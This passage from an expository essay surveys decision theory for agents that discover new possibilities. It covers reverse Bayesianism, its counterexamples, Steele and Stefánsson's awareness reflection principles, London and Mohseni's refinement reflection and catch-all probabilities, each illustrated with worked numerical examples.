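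Wentworth and Lorell's paper is about concepts and doesn't discuss what an agent should value. Many things people care about, such as friendship and fairness, may not be natural latents. Even a perfect translation can leave a value judgement open. If the diamond-making agent's old concept of carbon covered both isotopes, the translated goal gives the same value to a diamond made of either. But the agent can now tell the isotopes apart, and its old goal contains no reason for or against treating them differently.

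## What does rationality require when new possibilities are discovered?

Rationality places few limits on how an agent values a possibility it has just discovered. The best-known rule governs how the agent treats possibilities it already knew about, and other principles govern what it should expect before a discovery. None of them determines where a particular new outcome belongs in the agent's ranking.

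### Refinement and expansion

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson study awareness growth, which happens when an agent starts to consider possibilities it had left out. On their broad definition, an agent is unaware of a possibility if the agent can't factor it into a decision without more evidence or reflection. This includes people who have forgotten something familiar and early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect.

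In one of their examples, a tenant is deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one. At first, the tenant considers only whether the rent will rise. Then the tenant realises that the landlord could sell the flat. This is an expansion, because it adds a possibility to the old ones. Next, the tenant realises that interest rates could rise, which would make buying more expensive. This is a refinement, because it splits each old possibility in two. For example, "the rent rises" becomes "the rent and interest rates both rise" and "the rent rises but interest rates don't".

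The drinks robot could discover decaf in two ways. If someone installs a fourth button for decaf, the robot's set of drinks expands. If the robot finds out that the coffee button sometimes dispenses decaf, it refines "coffee" into two drinks.

### Reverse Bayesianism

In Bayesian decision theory, the standard rule for learning from evidence is to rule out the possibilities that conflict with the evidence and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. But the agent needs a prior probability for whatever it learns, so the rule doesn't cover possibilities the agent has never considered.

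In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for these cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are old possibilities that can't both be true, a discovery should leave their relative probability unchanged:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Here P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ is its probability afterwards. Suppose the tenant thought there was a 60% chance that the rent would rise and a 40% chance that it wouldn't. After thinking of a sale, the tenant gives it a probability of 20%. The other 80% must keep the old ratio of 3 to 2, so the tenant now gives a rise 48% and no rise 32%. The rule doesn't determine whether a sale should get 20%, 5% or 50%.

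Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences. One axiom requires the agent to keep the same preferences on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. Suppose the tenant gives renting a utility of 10 if the rent doesn't rise and 4 if it does, and gives buying a utility of 6 either way. Before the discovery, renting had an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so the tenant preferred it. Afterwards, the tenant must still prefer renting on the assumption that the landlord won't sell.

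The axiom doesn't determine how bad it would be to lose the flat. If that outcome has utility u, renting is now worth 0.32 × 10 + 0.48 × 4 + 0.2u = 5.12 + 0.2u. If buying is still worth 6 whatever the landlord does, the tenant's choice depends on u.

| Utility of losing the flat | Value of renting | Value of buying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 4.12 | 6 | Buy |
| 4.4 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 8 (the landlord pays generous compensation) | 6.72 | 6 | Rent |

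All three rows obey reverse Bayesianism and agree about every old outcome. As with decaf, the new utility could be any number.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) extends the rule to discoveries that come with evidence. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance of having disease A, 25% of B and 25% of C. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the test results rule out C2. On Piermont's account, the patient updates as if first dividing C's 25% between the variants and then ruling out C2 in the usual way. If the patient divides it equally, the new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

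A is still twice as likely as B, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide C's probability. Depending on the division, A's new probability could be anywhere between 1/2 and 2/3. Piermont also shows that if the evidence might rule out part of every old possibility, and doesn't fully include any of them, the rule permits almost any change. The patient only has to keep treating whatever seemed impossible before as impossible.

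### A coin with Stonehenge on it

Reverse Bayesianism has counterexamples even when applied only to old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson quote one from Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020). Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion a probability of 50% each. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead.

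The probability of heads should stay at 50%, because the coin is still fair. The probability of the lion should fall, perhaps to 45%, which leaves 5% for Stonehenge. But reverse Bayesianism requires heads to remain as likely as tails and as likely as the lion. Heads and tails must each be 50%, so the lion must be 50% too, which leaves nothing for Stonehenge.

The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses the general rule. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results, and proposes looking instead at the attitudes agents are already disposed to have towards propositions they haven't yet considered.

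In another counterexample, from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you they had to work late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, though you had already considered both. The discovery could also reverse an old preference, such as whether to confront your partner or say nothing.

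Steele and Stefánsson call it ad hoc to defend the rule by saying that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so the rule doesn't apply to it. This defence would also make the rule much less useful, since a defender could say the same about any previously known possibility whose probability changed.

Another reply is that you first add the party to your list and keep the old ratios, and soon after learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens in the second step to explain why you would learn anything. Even if the reply works, the rule describes only a brief intermediate state and places no limit on what you end up believing.

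Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but in a different way. Agents first revise the set of possibilities they consider, then extend their beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. This seems right for the coin, since you have to work out that Stonehenge is a kind of tails, not a third way for the coin to land, before you can decide where its probability should come from.

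Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule of this kind. Reverse Bayesianism works when a discovery has no bearing on the relative probabilities of two possibilities. For example, the tenant has no reason to change the relative probabilities of noisy and quiet neighbours after realising that the landlord could sell. But agents have to judge for themselves whether a discovery is relevant. Pettigrew also found that several arguments that support the same rule for responding to new evidence support different rules when applied to new awareness, which is a further reason for doubt.

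### Expecting to change your mind

Steele and Stefánsson think rationality requires more of agents who expect to become more aware. Suppose you are deciding whether to go to the beach. You think there is a 40% chance of sun, a 40% chance of cloud, and a 20% chance of some other weather you can't yet think of. According to their principle of Awareness Reflection, your present probability for sun should equal the probability you expect to give it once you have thought of the missing weather.

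If you break this rule, a bookmaker can exploit you. Suppose you now give sun a probability of 40% but are certain that you will later give it 30%. You would pay 40 cents now for a bet that pays $1 if it is sunny, then sell it back for 30 cents, losing 10 cents whatever the weather.

You can still expect your probabilities to change. You might think you are equally likely to end up with 60% for sun and 20% for cloud, or the reverse. Each averages 40%, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection, but you are certain to violate reverse Bayesianism.

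A second principle, Preference Awareness Reflection, applies the same idea to preferences. If you will become more aware and nothing else will happen, you should not predict that your ranking of two actions will change. So if you predict that you will prefer to stay at home once you think of the missing weather possibility, you should not prefer the beach now.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone who violates this principle would pay to lose options. If you prefer the beach but expect to change your mind, you should be willing to pay now to prevent yourself from staying at home later. They accept that it can make sense to restrict your own future choices. A father might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers, because he expects to be tempted to have another child. But he is guarding against a future self who remembers less, whereas your future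 self would be more aware than you are now.

The principle concerns the average of your possible future preferences, so you can satisfy it even if you think you will probably change your mind. Suppose the beach is currently better than home by 1, and you think there is a 60% chance that home will turn out to be better by 1 and a 40% chance that the beach will turn out to be better by 4. The beach's expected advantage is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, the same as now, so your present preference is consistent with the principle.

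These principles don't apply if the experience also changes your basic values, as Paul thinks some experiences do. They also don't cover a discovery that you didn't anticipate at all. A tenant who never suspected that anything was missing has no expectations about the discovery, so their current preferences have nothing to match.

### What is a coarse option worth?

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, propose a related principle for options that an agent has considered only in outline. According to their refinement reflection principle, such an option is worth what the agent expects it to be worth after thinking about it more carefully:

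U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here U₀(A) is the present utility of option A, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of two versions of A that the agent will learn to distinguish. q is the probability that A would turn out to be the first version, and E is the average over everything the agent might discover.

Suppose a customer in a café gives coffee a utility of 6 and tea 5, but has never thought about different kinds of coffee. If the customer orders "a coffee", two versions are equally likely to arrive, so q is 0.5. The customer thinks the three results in the table are equally likely.

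| Possible result of thinking about coffee | First version | Second version | Unspecified coffee | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions are good | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 (first version) |
| Only one is better than tea | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 (first version) |
| Both are worse than tea | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 (tea) |
| Average | | | 6 | 7 |

The average utility of an unspecified coffee is 6, the same as its present utility, so the customer satisfies the principle. But a customer who thinks before ordering can expect a utility of 7, because they can choose the better version in the first two cases and switch to tea in the third.

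London and Mohseni prove that thinking first has a positive expected value under certain conditions. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as their weighted average, and strictly larger if the numbers differ and both have some weight. So if the versions might differ in value, the better one has a higher expected utility than the unspecified option. They therefore advise agents to "refine, then maximize".

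The proof assumes that the agent refines one of its current best options. Refining a worse option helps only if one of its versions might beat the current best option. The agent must also be able to choose between the versions. If the café served whichever coffee was ready, the customer could still switch to tea in the third case, but the expected utility would be only (8 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 6.33. If tea had a utility of 3, the customer would never switch and would gain nothing.

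The basic theorem also assumes that the act of refining doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility. If each act reduces it by a fixed amount, and each refinement is expected to gain less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is less than that amount. Suppose the first three refinements have expected gains of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and each act of refining reduces utility by 0.25. The agent should stop after two, for a net expected gain of 0.9.

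The principle can require an agent to change its present ranking. Suppose the customer knows from experience that options they have only vaguely considered usually turn out 2 points worse than expected. The customer should then lower coffee's utility to 4 now and order tea, unless there is time to look into the coffees.

However, the principle constrains only the average. The customer would also satisfy it by expecting one version to have a utility of 100 and the other −88. Once the customer has distinguished an espresso from a filter coffee, the formula can't show which is better. The ranking has to come from something else, such as how much the customer likes strong tastes.

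Refinement can also help when an agent doesn't know how to weigh one value against another. London and Mohseni describe someone who cares about both honesty and compassion, and must choose between telling a friend the truth, which is more honest, and saying nothing, which is kinder. The person might think of a gentle way to tell the truth that is better than silence on both counts, and then they wouldn't need to weigh the two values against each other. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of revealing such an option, but they assume that the agent's beliefs about what it might find already leave room for one, so the theorem adds little to that assumption.

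Two people can benefit in the same way. In another of London and Mohseni's examples, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, they see only that they could fight over it or divide it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so dividing the orange that way is better for both than the division they had in mind.

### The catch-all

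An agent can represent what it hasn't thought of with a placeholder called a catch-all. The tenant's list might be "the rent rises", "the rent doesn't rise" and "something else happens". When the tenant thinks of a sale, "something else happens" splits into "the landlord sells" and "something else again". Every expansion of the list therefore refines the catch-all. London and Mohseni use the same device for actions that an agent hasn't considered.

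Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all such as "all other possibilities" makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent who can't conceive of some of those possibilities can't grasp the catch-all. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and argues that awareness growth consists in becoming better at telling possibilities apart, which orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate.

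Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest, "subjective" catch-all, which stands for whatever an agent suspects it has missed. This is a sensible compromise, because people often plan for "something going wrong" without a complete list of what that could be, but an agent that suspects nothing shouldn't count as having such a plan.

Sometimes an agent can estimate the probability of a catch-all from experience. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a formula for the chance that the next thing an agent comes across will be of a new kind:

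P(new kind) = (αk + θ) / (n + θ)

Here n is the number of things the agent has seen and k is the number of different kinds. θ reflects how likely the agent thought novelty was at the start, and α reflects how much each new kind makes it expect more. Suppose a drinks machine has served five coffees, three teas and two waters, with α = 0.2 and θ = 1. The chance that the next drink is a new kind is then (0.2 × 3 + 1) / (10 + 1), or about 15%. The formula gives the same answer whether the new drink would be delicious or poisonous, because it contains no information about value.

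Giving the catch-all a utility is harder. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which could have side effects nobody has thought of. Suppose a policymaker expects the plan to be better than doing nothing by 10 units of utility if only foreseen outcomes occur, but gives the catch-all a probability of 20%. If the policymaker maximises expected utility and rejects the plan, then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2x must be less than 0, where x is the plan's expected utility relative to doing nothing in the unforeseen cases. An observer can infer that the policymaker puts x below −40, but this doesn't help someone who is still deciding what value to give x.

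In later work, Karni and Vierø interpret the utility of a catch-all as how much the agent likes or dislikes surprises in general. Steele and Stefánsson think the agent can use more specific evidence. For example, the policymaker might look at how the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies turned out and conclude that they were mostly bad.

That record may be difficult to use because the decision can depend on whether the policymaker counts a single case as comparable. Suppose the policymaker finds ten comparable technologies, nine with unforeseen effects worth −5 each and one with effects worth −500. The average is −54.5, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 54.5 = −2.9, and the policymaker should reject it. If the policymaker excluded the one disaster, the average would be −5 and the plan would be worth 7, so the policymaker should accept it.

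The refinement reflection principle applies to the catch-all too. If the policymaker expects the unforeseen effects to be worth −54.5 on average, they should give the catch-all that value now. But when they discover a particular side effect, such as a change in the colour of the sky, they can't just give it a value of −54.5. They have to work out how much a differently coloured sky would matter, and they can't get that from the average for all unforeseen effects.
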